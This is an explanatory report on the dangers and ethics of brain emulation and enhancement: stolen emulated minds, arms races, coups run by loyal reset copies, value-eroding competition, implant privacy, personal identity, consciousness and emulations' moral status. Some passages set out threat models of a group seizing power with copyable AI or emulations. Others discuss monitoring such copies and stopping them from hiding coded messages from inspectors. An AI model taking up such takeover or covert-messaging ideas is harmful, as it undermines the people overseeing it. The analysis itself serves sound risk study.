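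## What dangers would emulated and enhanced people bring?

The greatest danger is probably that a small group could seize power with emulated copies of a few loyal people, because it would no longer need anyone else's cooperation. Thieves might also steal emulated minds, countries might fight over them, and competition might gradually strip them of traits that aren't profitable. Enhancement would change the world more slowly, but it could widen inequality, and implants could expose private thoughts. AI systems will probably pose several of these dangers sooner.

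### Stolen minds and stolen computers

An emulated person would be a file that anyone with suitable hardware could run. A thief could force a copied engineer to work for nothing, or question her about her employer's secrets. If she refused, he could restart her from the same moment and try a different threat or lie, and she would remember none of the earlier attempts. Gizmodo reports that Anders Sandberg worries about bootleg copies of minds and about who would own a brain scan.

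The size of the file gives some protection against theft. Its 2.7 petabytes of synapse data would take 25 days to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, which gives a competent security team time to notice. However, an employee could carry the data out of the building on about 90 large hard drives.

Theft of computing time may be the bigger problem. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the risk from emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if processor time is easy to steal. A hostile emulation that broke into a data centre could run more copies of itself there, and they could attack the next one. Computer worms already spread this way,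 but an emulation, unlike a worm, could also study new defences and invent ways around them.

The Carboncopies Foundation sees no threat of large-scale violence from emulations. It argues that few people want to destroy humanity, and that anyone who did would be noticed for using enormous amounts of electricity and buying suspicious quantities of hardware. This is a good point on 2026 hardware, because the 20,000 GPUs needed for one emulation would draw about 14 megawatts, roughly as much as 10,000 American homes. But the argument works less well against someone who steals computing time in a data centre that already uses that much power, and it will weaken as computers become more efficient.

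### Why scarce computing power would be safer

Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If the first emulation needs a billion-dollar machine, its owners can't run a million copies the next day. Governments would have years to see what emulations can do, write laws and fix security flaws. If computers are already cheap when someone makes the last neuroscience discovery that emulation requires, the first emulation could be copied into a huge workforce almost at once.

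*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) measures "overshoot", the number of emulations that $1 million buys on the day the technology first works. Sandberg simulated 100,000 possible futures, with random values for the level of detail required, the budget, the growth of computing power and the progress of scanning and neuroscience. Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

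If hardware is the last piece to arrive, the overshoot is between 0.001 and 1, and people get plenty of warning, because researchers will already have emulated smaller animals and be waiting for a large enough computer. If neuroscience is last, the breakthrough may surprise people who had stopped paying attention to the field. The overshoot is then often below 1,000, but some simulations gave billions or more. Sandberg doubts that the most extreme cases should be taken seriously. His inputs were mostly his own guesses.

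A rough calculation shows how much the date matters. It assumes the hardware for one emulation costs $1 billion in 2026 and the price then falls tenfold every 6.4 years. The last row uses 2064, the median arrival date among Sandberg's simulations in which emulation arrived.

| Year of the first emulation | Emulations for $1 million | Emulations for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 2045 | 0.9 | 900 |
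| 2064 | 870 | 870,000 |

Owners could also spend the extra computing power on speed, as far as the hardware allowed.

Eckersley and Sandberg more tentatively suggest scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Many scans would then be ready when emulation first worked, so the first emulated population would be larger. If scanning came last, Sandberg expects that a few brains might become the templates for a great many emulations. But scanning early tends to make neuroscience the last requirement to be met, and that is also when the largest overshoots happen. The two recommendations are compatible only if neuroscientists learn enough while computers are still expensive.

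They also tentatively favour open research and free software, provided people can keep the computers secure. Open methods would make it harder for one group to gain a monopoly. But if computers are hopelessly insecure, openness may be more dangerous because it would give attackers the same tools.

Tight control would also make it easier to enhance emulations slowly. Editing an emulation to make it more intelligent might also change its values, so small changes with long gaps between them would be safer. A single owner could choose to work this way, but if everyone had the software, every group would have to do the same. The first volunteers may not be patient either, since they would have agreed to a fatal scan by an unproven method.

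### Arms races and war

A country that restricted emulation might fall behind one that didn't. Shulman points out that if emulations made economies double every few weeks, a lead in productivity could soon give one country most of the world's economic and military power. With a doubling time of one month, a country with a six-month lead would have an economy 64 times as large as that of a rival growing at the same rate. Other governments might abandon their safety rules to keep up, or attack before the gap became too wide.

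Shulman also thinks his superorganisms, groups of copies willing to die for a shared aim, would be harder to deter. He imagines a country that could destroy its enemy in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, which is a strong reason not to attack. A superorganism could regard the same losses as routine, because it would make new copies once it had built more hardware.

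This example exaggerates the difference, since retaliation would also destroy the power stations and chip factories that the copies needed. But even emulations who want to live would have less to fear from a nuclear strike than people with only one body, if each emulation had a recent backup in a distant bunker.

The same imbalance could make conflict between emulated and biological people more dangerous. Biological people would fear losing their jobs and then their political influence, while emulations would fear the people who controlled their electricity. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience nearly three years in one day of negotiations. Each side might therefore see an advantage in acting before the other could respond.

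### Seizing power with loyal copies

Dictators have always needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can leak documents, and police officers can fail to turn up. A group that owned emulations could choose one person who would do none of these things, test her thoroughly, and copy her into every important post.

Shulman describes an "ideologically uniform" army, police force and bureaucracy, whose members are all copied from the same saved state. Regular resets would leave them no time to develop doubts. With cheap enough hardware, one copy could watch every resident. Shulman notes that such a government could enforce a liberal constitution or ban dangerous weapons, but could also impose a totalitarian system that never ended.

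Resets would also make whistleblowing less likely. A civil servant may need months to realise that a series of harmless-looking orders adds up to a coup, so a copy whose memory is reset every day might never realise it.

*Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson's reply, objects that evolution has already adapted people to working in loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably reduce some other ability, such as mental agility. It adds that copies need property rights to protect them from theft or enslavement by other people's copies, and that once a legal system exists, a group gains less by relying on loyalty alone. These are good objections to the claim that one superorganism would outcompete everyone economically. They are weaker as arguments that a coup would fail, because its leaders need to control only certain institutions and may accept an inefficient government if it obeys them.

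Limited hardware is a better safeguard for now. If each emulation needs 20,000 H100s, all the AI chips expected by the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 of them, and emulated soldiers would also need robot bodies. But a few hundred copies could still do a lot of damage as commanders, auditors and computer administrators.

Copying voters would be a simpler way to take over. Suppose that every adult emulation has a vote and that an election turns on 100,000 votes. If each copy needs 15 minutes to vote and costs $40,000 an hour to run, winning the election would cost $1 billion and take 2,000 machines about 12.5 hours. Allowing one vote per original person would prevent this, but it would deny a separate vote to a copy who had lived independently for 20 years. A waiting period before new copies could vote would let her vote and make cheating more expensive, though a rich group could still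 afford to wait once hardware became cheap.

Shulman's main check on power is joint inspection. Rival governments would each contribute copies of emulated people to a team that monitored everyone for treaty breaches. The team would run inside open-source software that all sides had examined, and any member could warn the world. Messages would have to be short and public, to make it hard to hide codes in them, and regular resets would stop the inspectors from taking military secrets home. The scheme needs hardware that no side can secretly alter, which may be harder to guarantee than trustworthy software.

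Simpler rules would help too. A government could require the army, the courts and the data centres to use copies of different people, so that control of all three didn't depend on one person's loyalty. It could also limit the number of copies of anyone in public office and keep biological people in posts where they could refuse an order. These rules would have to be in place before any group gained a decisive lead.

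### Would competition remove what makes us human?

Even if nobody seized power, people might lose much of what they value through ordinary competition, a danger Bostrom described in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. Evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants, which so far has luckily included minds capable of joy. If minds could copy themselves, selection would work much faster and might stop favouring such traits.

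Suppose two groups of emulations begin with equal numbers on a fixed amount of hardware. One group works all the time. The other spends some of its time on music and jokes, and so earns less. Each month both groups rent hardware in proportion to their earnings, and the first group can afford 10% more per member. After 25 months it outnumbers the second by 11 to 1. After 50 months the ratio is 117 to 1, and the second group makes up less than 1% of the population, even though nobody has attacked it or banned its music.

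One objection is that play is useful, since art, humour and conversation help people rest, learn and attract allies. Bostrom replied that many such activities may have evolved as displays of ability that use up time and resources, and that a mind whose abilities others could measure directly might not need to display them.

In Bostrom's most disturbing scenario, minds might hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules bought from others, because standard parts would do each job better. Eventually nothing might remain of the original person except a collection of efficient programs, possibly none of them conscious. In *Superintelligence*, he compared such a civilisation to "a Disneyland without children". This could happen only if a mind can do the same work without consciousness, and nobody knows whether it can.

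Bostrom also distinguished between becoming a smaller share of the population and dying out. People who enjoy leisure could survive as a shrinking share of a growing population if they owned property and could protect it. They could not survive this way in the 117-to-1 example, which assumes that everyone lives on wages and that the amount of hardware never increases.

Taxes on pure work or subsidies for play could change which way of life wins, but a country that adopted them might lose out to one that didn't. Bostrom therefore thought that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, could reliably control this kind of evolution. Shulman agrees that coordination would help and thinks loyal copies would make a singleton easier to create, but he recognises that a singleton with bad values could be permanent. Constitutions try to prevent this kind of concentrated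 power. A safer compromise would be rules on copying and editing that many governments enforce together, if they could agree on them.

### Hanson's more favourable view

Hanson accepts that most emulated people, or "ems", would earn barely enough to pay for their hardware, but denies that their lives would be miserable. In *The Age of Em* he points out that a virtual body need never feel hunger, disease or severe pain. Most ems would be copies of people who love their work, and they would still have friends, jokes and love affairs. He observes that most people in history were poor by modern standards, and many were glad to be alive.

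In his reply to Shulman, Hanson also compares ems to farmers, who have long faced starvation if they couldn't grow enough on their land. His idea that ems could agree in advance to stop when they ran out of money is less reassuring than he intends. An em who agrees may change her mind later, and an employer who can choose among millions of candidates will pick those who complain least.

Biological people would lose their wages but might grow rich from shares and land. Hanson compares them to retired people today, whom workers support and don't try to rob. The comparison holds only for people who own assets when the change begins.

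Hanson and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to. Hanson's ems stay recognisably human because engineers can make only modest changes to them, but he expects this period to last only a year or two of calendar time. Bostrom worries about what happens once deeper changes become possible. Hanson may be right about the first few years, but that would give little reason to expect the next hundred to be safe.

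### More intelligence without better morals

Enhanced people would still have ordinary bodies and one vote each, so most of the dangers of copying would not apply to them. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu described a different danger in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity* (2008). They argued that causing great harm is much easier than doing equally great good. As knowledge spreads, more people become able to build weapons that could kill millions, and just one of them using such a weapon would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Raising everyone's intelligence without improving their morals would therefore make a catastrophe more likely.

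Suppose that 1,000 people could each cause a global catastrophe, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The annual risk is about 1%. If greater intelligence raises the number of people who could do this to 100,000, the risk becomes 63%. Halving each person's chance of doing so reduces the risk only to 39%. For this reason, Persson and Savulescu wanted moral enhancement to reach everyone and suggested looking for biological methods as well as relying on education.

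John Harris, another philosopher, objected in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that moral behaviour depends largely on reasoning, so more intelligent people should become better at it. He also feared that a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would take away the freedom that gives good behaviour its value. Elizabeth Fenton argued in *The Perils of Failing to Enhance* (2010) that developing moral enhancement would take a great deal of science, so holding back intelligence enhancement might delay it.

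No existing moral enhancement would prevent these dangers. Researchers have often suggested the hormone oxytocin, but it can make people favour their own group over outsiders, which might make conflict worse.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen starts from much the same asymmetry but expects extra intelligence to help well-meaning people more than dangerous ones. Both arguments could be partly right, because intelligence helps most where defenders outnumber attackers and have time to learn from mistakes, and least where a single attack could be fatal. For the next few decades, though, selecting embryos for a gain of 3 to 6 IQ points would barely change how many people could build such a weapon.

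### Who could afford it?

Herasight reportedly charges up to $50,000, more than most parents could pay, and IVF costs extra. If rich families chose the best of ten embryos in every generation, and their children mostly married each other, a gain of 3.4 IQ points each time would add up to about 10 points after three generations. That would be noticeable across a whole class of people, though private schools and inherited money would probably still matter more. Iterated selection could produce a much wider gap in a single generation.

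Falling prices might limit the damage, and a government could pay for everyone. But some of the benefit of intelligence comes from being ahead of other people, as when students compete for university places. Parents who disliked the technology might feel forced to use it so that their children didn't fall behind.

Emulation could create far more inequality. A rich person could run at five times human speed, or own hundreds of copies of the best workers, while a poor emulation might have to stop running whenever she missed a payment. If scanning stayed expensive after computing became cheap, most jobs might go to copies of a few people who could afford an early scan.

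### Privacy and coercion through implants

Kitamura lists privacy, inequality and loss of autonomy among the risks of brain–computer interfaces, but does not measure any of them. An experiment reported in 2025 gives some support to the concern about privacy. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that paralysed volunteers only imagined saying. They could sometimes also detect numbers that the volunteers were silently counting, although nobody had asked the volunteers to communicate them.

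The same team tested two protections. They trained the decoder to ignore inner speech, and they made it start only when the user imagined an unusual password, which it recognised more than 98% of the time. Current implants therefore can't read a person's mind at will, but keeping private thought separate from intended speech depends partly on software that the company controls.

An attacker who hacked an implant that writes signals into the brain might also cause pain or alter the user's mood. Users can also become dependent on a manufacturer. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that Second Sight had stopped supporting its retinal implants, leaving more than 350 people with obsolete technology in their eyes. If an implant became part of how someone thought, a company or government that could switch it off would have great power over them.

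People may be pressured into enhancement more often than they are openly forced. An employer could offer better jobs to people with implants, and an army could make implants a condition of joining certain units. People could still legally refuse, but they would miss out on those jobs or units. No healthy person faces this choice yet, because no implant makes people better at ordinary work.

### Which dangers do AI systems share?

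In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, the abstract of a talk he gave at Oxford, Shulman (2010) applied his argument about loyal copies to any intelligent software that people could copy cheaply, not just brain emulations. AI companies already run many copies of the same model. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that even distilled emulations, which are cheaper, will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at mental work, so a group planning a coup would be more likely to use AI.

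| Danger | AI systems | What human-derived minds add |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Thieves can copy a trained model | The file contains a person and her memories |
| Loyal staff | One model can fill many posts | An owner can copy someone already devoted to him |
| Competition | AI may outcompete people | People may change themselves to keep up |
| Extra voters | None while AI systems cannot vote | Copies could claim the original's vote |
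| Unequal access | The best systems may cost more | Parents can pass on genetic advantages |
| Loss of privacy | AI can draw conclusions from what people say and do | Implants can detect unspoken words |

An emulated dictator would have human motives, which might make him easier to understand and bargain with than an AI system. But he might also want revenge or glory, and many people would find it harder to switch him off than an AI.

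### Law and guidance in 2026

No country appears to have a law written for emulated people. Computer-crime laws would cover the theft of an emulation as data, but they don't address whether an emulated person's owner may reset her or how many votes her copies should have.

The law on implants is more developed. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed similar measures in 2025. Since 2023, companies seeking to sell a new internet-connected medical device in the United States have had to show regulators how they will find and fix its security flaws.

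The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Its preamble mentions brain–computer interfaces as one possible means of such manipulation. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that calls for protecting mental privacy and freedom of thought.

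A 2008 American law bars employers and health insurers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information. It would protect workers whose parents had not used embryo selection, but only from employers who looked at their genes. An employer who preferred applicants with higher test scores could still favour genetically enhanced people.

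## Is an emulation the same person, is it conscious, and what is it owed?

In a 2020 survey, just over half of the philosophers who answered thought that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would kill that person, while about a quarter thought the person would survive. Their answers concern identity and don't settle whether the emulation would be conscious, meaning that it would have subjective experiences. An emulation could be conscious and still be a different person from the original, as an identical twin is. People might also owe it decent treatment before anyone knows whether it can feel.

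### Two people who remember being Dave

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines that engineers scan a man called Dave without harming him. Afterwards there are two conscious beings: BioDave, who has the original brain and body, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. Both remember Dave's childhood, and both expect to go home to his family. Most people would say that DigiDave is a copy and BioDave is Dave, so BioDave keeps the house and the bank account.

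If that is right, a destructive scan looks like death. It would produce the same DigiDave, and the only difference is that BioDave would no longer exist. Destroying BioDave's brain seems unlikely to make DigiDave the same person as him.

They can't both be Dave in the strict sense of being the same individual. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, explains that if both were Dave, they would also be the same individual as each other, so one could not die while the other lived. It compares uploading to an early embryo splitting into identical twins. Neither twin is the original embryo, but it is hard to say that the embryo died.

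The closest-continuer theory is one way to argue that a person survives destructive uploading. It holds that Dave is whichever later being is most closely related to him. That is BioDave, the biological original, if he still exists, and otherwise DigiDave, the upload. The theory fits many people's intuitions, but it makes DigiDave's identity depend on events elsewhere. If the scanner failed to destroy the original brain, DigiDave would not be Dave, even though DigiDave himself would be no different.

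Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity matters less than people think. In his example, surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a new body, and both people wake up with his memories and character. If only one half had survived the operation, most people would say the man had survived. Having two survivors can hardly be as bad as having none, yet he can't be identical to both. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, the overlapping chain of memories, intentions and traits that links a person to his future self. On this view, Dave should regard a destructive scan as about as good as ordinary survival, as long as DigiDave is conscious and accurate.

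Parfit's view is harder to accept after BioDave and DigiDave have separated. Suppose BioDave learns a day after the scan that he is about to die. DigiDave will carry on with everything except that day's memories, so Parfit would say that BioDave is losing little more than a day, but few people in BioDave's position would find this comforting.

In *Uploading and Branching Identity* (2015), Michael Cerullo argued that a person's life can fork, so Dave continues as both BioDave and DigiDave, who are not the same person as each other. This treats the two equally, but it gives up the rule that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Cerullo and Parfit would give Dave much the same advice before the scan, and they disagree mainly about whether to call the result identity.

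Susan Schneider is more doubtful that an emulation would be the same person. In *Artificial You* (2019) she criticises the idea that a person is a pattern of information, because two computers could run the same pattern without being one person. She thinks a person probably has to follow a continuous path through space and time. DigiDave, the emulation made from Dave's scan, does not, since engineers could send the scan data to a dozen computers at once. This requirement explains why BioDave, the biological Dave, seems to be the real one. It doesn't settle which half would be the original person in Parfit's divided brain case, since both halves follow a continuous path from the original.

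### Replacing Dave a little at a time

Chalmers also gives an argument that Dave could survive. Suppose that engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job, and that he stays conscious throughout. If Dave<sub>*n*</sub> is the person after *n* months, the argument is:

1. For every *n* below 100, Dave<sub>*n*+1</sub> is the same person as Dave<sub>*n*</sub>.
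2. Therefore Dave<sub>100</sub>, who has no biological brain left, is the same person as Dave.

Anyone who rejects the first step has to say that replacing 1% of a brain can end a person's life. Engineers could shrink the steps to one neuron each, and people lose single neurons without dying. A critic could say instead that Dave survives to a slightly smaller degree each month until nothing of him is left. But then the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might be slowly killing us too.

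Chalmers then imagines speeding up the process until the whole brain is replaced at once. If Dave can survive replacement over years, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive it over hours or seconds. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argued in 2016 that people are therefore wrong to prefer gradual replacement to scanning and copying. The best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship seems to remain the same ship when its owners replace one plank at a time, but a duplicate built from scratch seems to be a different ship.

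Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person would survive destructive uploading, but says he would hesitate to try it. He would be happy to undergo gradual uploading, but it would need something like a tiny robot for every neuron, and nobody knows how to build one. The known scanning methods all destroy the brain.

Gradual replacement also only postpones the problem of two copies. Once Dave is entirely digital, an engineer can duplicate him, and neither copy has a better claim to be Dave. Moving him to a new server also normally means writing a copy there and deleting the old one. Anyone who thinks destructive scanning kills the person would need to explain why this move would not kill Dave.

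| View | Destructive scan | Gradual replacement | Copy, with the original alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person needs a living human brain | Dave dies | Dave eventually dies | Only BioDave is Dave |
| Closest continuer | Dave survives | Dave survives | Only BioDave is Dave |
| Parfit | What matters survives | What matters survives | What matters survives twice |
| Branching | Dave survives | Dave survives | Dave survives as both |
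| Schneider | Dave probably dies | Unclear | Only BioDave is Dave |

### What philosophers answered in 2020

The survey results come from Bourget and Chalmers's *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). Of the 7,685 philosophers they invited, 1,785 completed the survey and about 1,000 answered the question on uploading. The survey also included a question about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter.

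| | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain replaced by a digital emulation | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Teletransporter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |

Unlike uploading, the teletransporter produces a living brain, which probably explains why fewer respondents called it death. Some may think a person has to be biological, and others may doubt that a computer can be conscious. Doubt about computer consciousness would also explain why 43.7% favoured a psychological view of identity but only 27.5% thought people would survive uploading. The survey shows what philosophers believe, but Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that these beliefs are a guide to the truth.

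### Would consciousness fade as the neurons went?

Robin Hanson's *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, summarises a philosophical paper that says emulation can't make anyone immortal if emulations aren't conscious. Functionalists think emulations could be conscious, because they hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what the parts are made of. Others think consciousness requires biology.

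Chalmers's main argument for functionalism again replaces a brain bit by bit, but now asks what happens to experience. Each artificial neuron responds to its inputs exactly as the old one did, so the person's behaviour never changes. There are three possibilities:

- Consciousness vanishes suddenly. If it vanished when engineers replaced some large part, they could repeat the experiment in smaller steps. Eventually either the change would be gradual or a single neuron would make the difference between full consciousness and none, which is very hard to believe.
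- Consciousness fades. Halfway through, the person might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that the sunset was a beautiful red. She would be badly wrong about her own experience, with nothing in her thinking or behaviour to show it.
- Consciousness stays. Chalmers thinks this is by far the most plausible.

The argument assumes perfect replacements. A real emulation would leave out some of the brain's detail, and if the omission changed how the simulated neurons behaved, the argument would not apply. The argument gives good reason to think a nearly perfect emulation would be conscious, but much less reason to think a rough one would be.

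### Searle's water pipes

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is best known for the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions written in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand them or the questions. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

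Searle also considered a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is close to an emulation. He imagined the man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In his view, brains have causal powers that a model of them lacks, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet.

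Chalmers replies that copying a system's organisation preserves some of its properties but not others. For example, a simulated computer really does compute, but a simulated storm isn't wet. Searle assumes consciousness is like wetness, while functionalists think it is like computing. The pipes make functionalism look absurd, but brains have experiences even though it is also hard to see how three pounds of cells could.

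Searle also discussed gradual replacement in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He imagined a patient who goes blind as surgeons replace her brain with chips and, to her horror, hears her own voice say that she can see. Chalmers would ask where in her brain these horrified thoughts occur, since by assumption every part of it works as before.

In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 67.1% of respondents said the Chinese room doesn't understand, and 17.8% said it does. But 39.2% thought some future AI systems would be conscious, while 26.8% rejected this. Many philosophers apparently think Searle is right about the room but not about every possible machine.

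### Integrated information theory

According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a single whole. The theory measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi). In simplified form,

Φ = the smallest difference that any cut would make to the system's cause-and-effect structure.

Each cut divides the system into two parts and blocks one part's influence on the other. Suppose neuron A influences neuron B, but B doesn't influence A. Blocking influence from B to A changes nothing, so Φ is zero. If each neuron influences the other, either cut makes a difference, so Φ is above zero. Brains contain many such loops, which is why the theory gives parts of them a high Φ.

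An emulation contains the same loops in its software, but only physical causes matter under the theory. In a computer, these are the transistors, each of which directly affects only a few others. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay et al., 2024) analysed a simple computer that perfectly simulated a small network. The network formed one integrated whole, while the computer broke up into many small parts with little integration, whatever program it ran. On this theory, an emulated person running on ordinary GPUs would not be conscious, even if she wrote moving poems about her feelings. She might be conscious on special hardware that physically reproduced the brain's loops.

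The theory therefore implies that artificial neurons wired together in Dave's head might preserve his consciousness, but moving their work to a conventional computer would remove it, and he would never say that he noticed. Chalmers considers such a mismatch between what Dave experiences and what he says not credible, but supporters of the theory accept it.

Integrated information theory also gives some simple grids of logic gates a higher Φ than a human brain, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. In 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience, though many others thought the label unfair. The theory's conclusion about emulations is a reason to doubt that they feel, but not a strong reason to rule it out.

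### Treating an emulated mouse like a mouse

Philosophers usually discuss what people owe an emulation in terms of moral status, which a being has if its interests count for its own sake. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that two beings can differ in moral status only if they differ in some relevant way. An artificial mind that shared every relevant feature of a human would therefore deserve similar consideration. People who think biology is relevant can accept this principle and still deny that any computer would qualify. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong add that philosophers still disagree about whether consciousness is necessary or even sufficient for moral status.

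*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a rule that researchers can follow without first settling these disputes. As BioEdge reports it, they should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal and treat it accordingly. If it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, they should not pinch an emulated mouse's simulated tail. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggested that researchers could give emulations virtual painkillers or leave out the pain system.

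Sandberg's rule is much more cautious than weighing harms by their probability. Suppose a laboratory can replace an experiment on 1,000 living mice with 100,000 runs of an emulated mouse, and there is a 1% chance that the emulation suffers. The expected number of suffering mice is 1,000 either way. Under Sandberg's rule, all 100,000 runs count as suffering, so the emulated experiment is 100 times worse. The choice between the two approaches hardly matters where virtual painkillers would work, because researchers could easily prevent most of the possible suffering. It would matter for research on pain itself.

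Sandberg worries more about early human emulations, because a flawed scan might produce someone with brain damage. He thinks her makers would have a duty to care for her. MercatorNet quotes him arguing that if it would be wrong to let a human in that condition die, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. A project that needed many attempts could therefore become responsible for many patients. Pausing them until someone could repair them might be kinder, but Sandberg is unsure whether it would be acceptable.

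*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that builds an emulation called Emma from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers, then adjusts her by trial and error. She spends the equivalent of several million years in a barely coherent state before her thinking even resembles dreaming or psychosis. When she can finally think clearly, the company secretly puts her in virtual worlds to test whether she is safe. Emma is not the same person as any of the volunteers, so none of them survives as her, but she could still suffer.

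The timescale is invented, but researchers already fill gaps in their data by adjusting a model until it behaves properly. Bradley and Saad don't claim that it is impossible to make such minds safe without wronging them, but they conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating them until developers know how to do so.

### Metzinger's moratorium

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global ban, until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. His main fear is that anyone who made one suffering system could copy it millions of times. He thinks a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, has states that it wants to escape, and experiences those states as its own.

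Caviola and Saad asked their 67 experts about a shorter moratorium on creating digital minds, lasting until 2040. Opinions were mixed but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters thought it would give society time to prepare. Opponents worried that digital minds might then arrive when more was at stake, and that developers would have less experience of making them safe.

A ban would also be hard to define as long as people disagree about which systems could be conscious. A functionalist might think the ban clearly covers an accurate mouse emulation, while a supporter of integrated information theory might see no risk of consciousness in an emulation run on an ordinary computer.

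Sandberg told Live Science that reasoning alone probably won't settle whether software can suffer, and that people may have to build a human emulation and ask her. Her answer would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because an accurate emulation of someone who says she is conscious will say so too, whether or not it is conscious. Researchers might learn more by checking what causes the emulation to say so, but philosophers would probably still disagree about the result. This uncertainty is a reason to wait, at least for projects whose emulations could be in pain.

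### Consent, deletion and ownership

Someone who volunteers for a destructive scan is agreeing to die, and may or may not wake up as the emulation. Sandberg compares this to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. If the emulation is the same person as the volunteer, she consented before the scan, but if she is someone new, she is bound by a stranger's agreement. A sensible rule would require asking for her consent again as soon as she could give it, and would let her refuse the work the volunteer had promised to do.

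Jeffrey Brown, quoted by the McGovern Institute, worries that people could harm themselves by giving up their health or agency to a digital model that isn't really them. Even an excellent copy would not help a volunteer who wanted to live longer herself.

How serious it is to delete an emulation also depends on one's view of identity. Suppose an emulation starts from a copy saved at nine in the morning, and her employer deletes her at five and restarts the saved copy. Parfit would say she has lost eight hours of memories, much as if she had taken a drug that erased the day. On Schneider's view, she may be a separate individual who has died. Carl Shulman's plan to delete workers after every short task would therefore either make them forget a little or kill them in enormous numbers. If she had lived apart for ten years and made her own friends, deleting her would be a very serious loss on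 either view.

Sandberg calls the milder cases "partial deaths". He also asks whether an emulation could volunteer for a fatal experiment, knowing that a backup would take her place. The backup would remember agreeing to it but not the pain, and the copy who suffered would be dead and unable to object. Current research ethics rules forbid some self-experiments even when the volunteer is willing, and the backup case seems like a good reason to keep such rules.

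Copying would also complicate ordinary law. Sandberg asks whether a contract or a marriage would bind both copies, whether both would be guilty of a crime committed before the split, and whether an inactive backup would own a share of the property. In Dave's case, a fair court could probably give BioDave the house, because DigiDave has less use for it. The court would have no such reason to choose between two digital Daves, so people should decide how to divide their property before they are copied.

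Owning the computer should not mean owning the person who runs on it. The law could require a hardware owner to store an emulation who stops paying instead of deleting her, just as a landlord can evict a tenant but can't kill him. Storing her would cost very little compared with running her. But if nobody ever restarts her, she is not much better off than if she had died, so a right to storage would mean little without some prospect of running again.

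### Can the virtual flies of 2026 feel anything?

The fly models of 2026 almost certainly have no experiences. Responding to a sensor doesn't show that a system has them, since a smoke alarm does that too. Some people nevertheless thought Eon's fly was more than a model. Marginal Revolution's *A Fly Has Been Uploaded* (2026) called it "not a simulation" because the virtual world activates its sensors and its neurons respond. When other developers connected the male fly's connectome to video games in September, a Reddit user suggested that they were torturing it. Mineault replied that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

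It isn't obvious that living flies are conscious either. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 34.5% of respondents thought that some flies are, and 38.4% thought that none are. Experiments have found that flies have some abilities that accompany consciousness in humans. Bruno van Swinderen recorded the brain activity of flies in a virtual reality arena and found that they attend to one object at a time, according to the University of Queensland's *What do flies think about* (2020). UC San Diego (2022) reported that flies have a working memory, which distraction can disrupt. These results are suggestive, but a simple machine could attend and remember without feeling anything.

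Researchers could look for the same abilities in a fly model. The table compares living flies with the spiking brain model that Eon used.

| Possible sign of experience | Living flies | Eon's brain model |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity without a stimulus | Yes | No |
| Attention to one object at a time | Yes | Not shown |
| Working memory that distraction disrupts | Yes | Not shown |
| Learning to avoid punishment | Yes | No |
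| Different responses when hungry or full | Yes | Largely absent |

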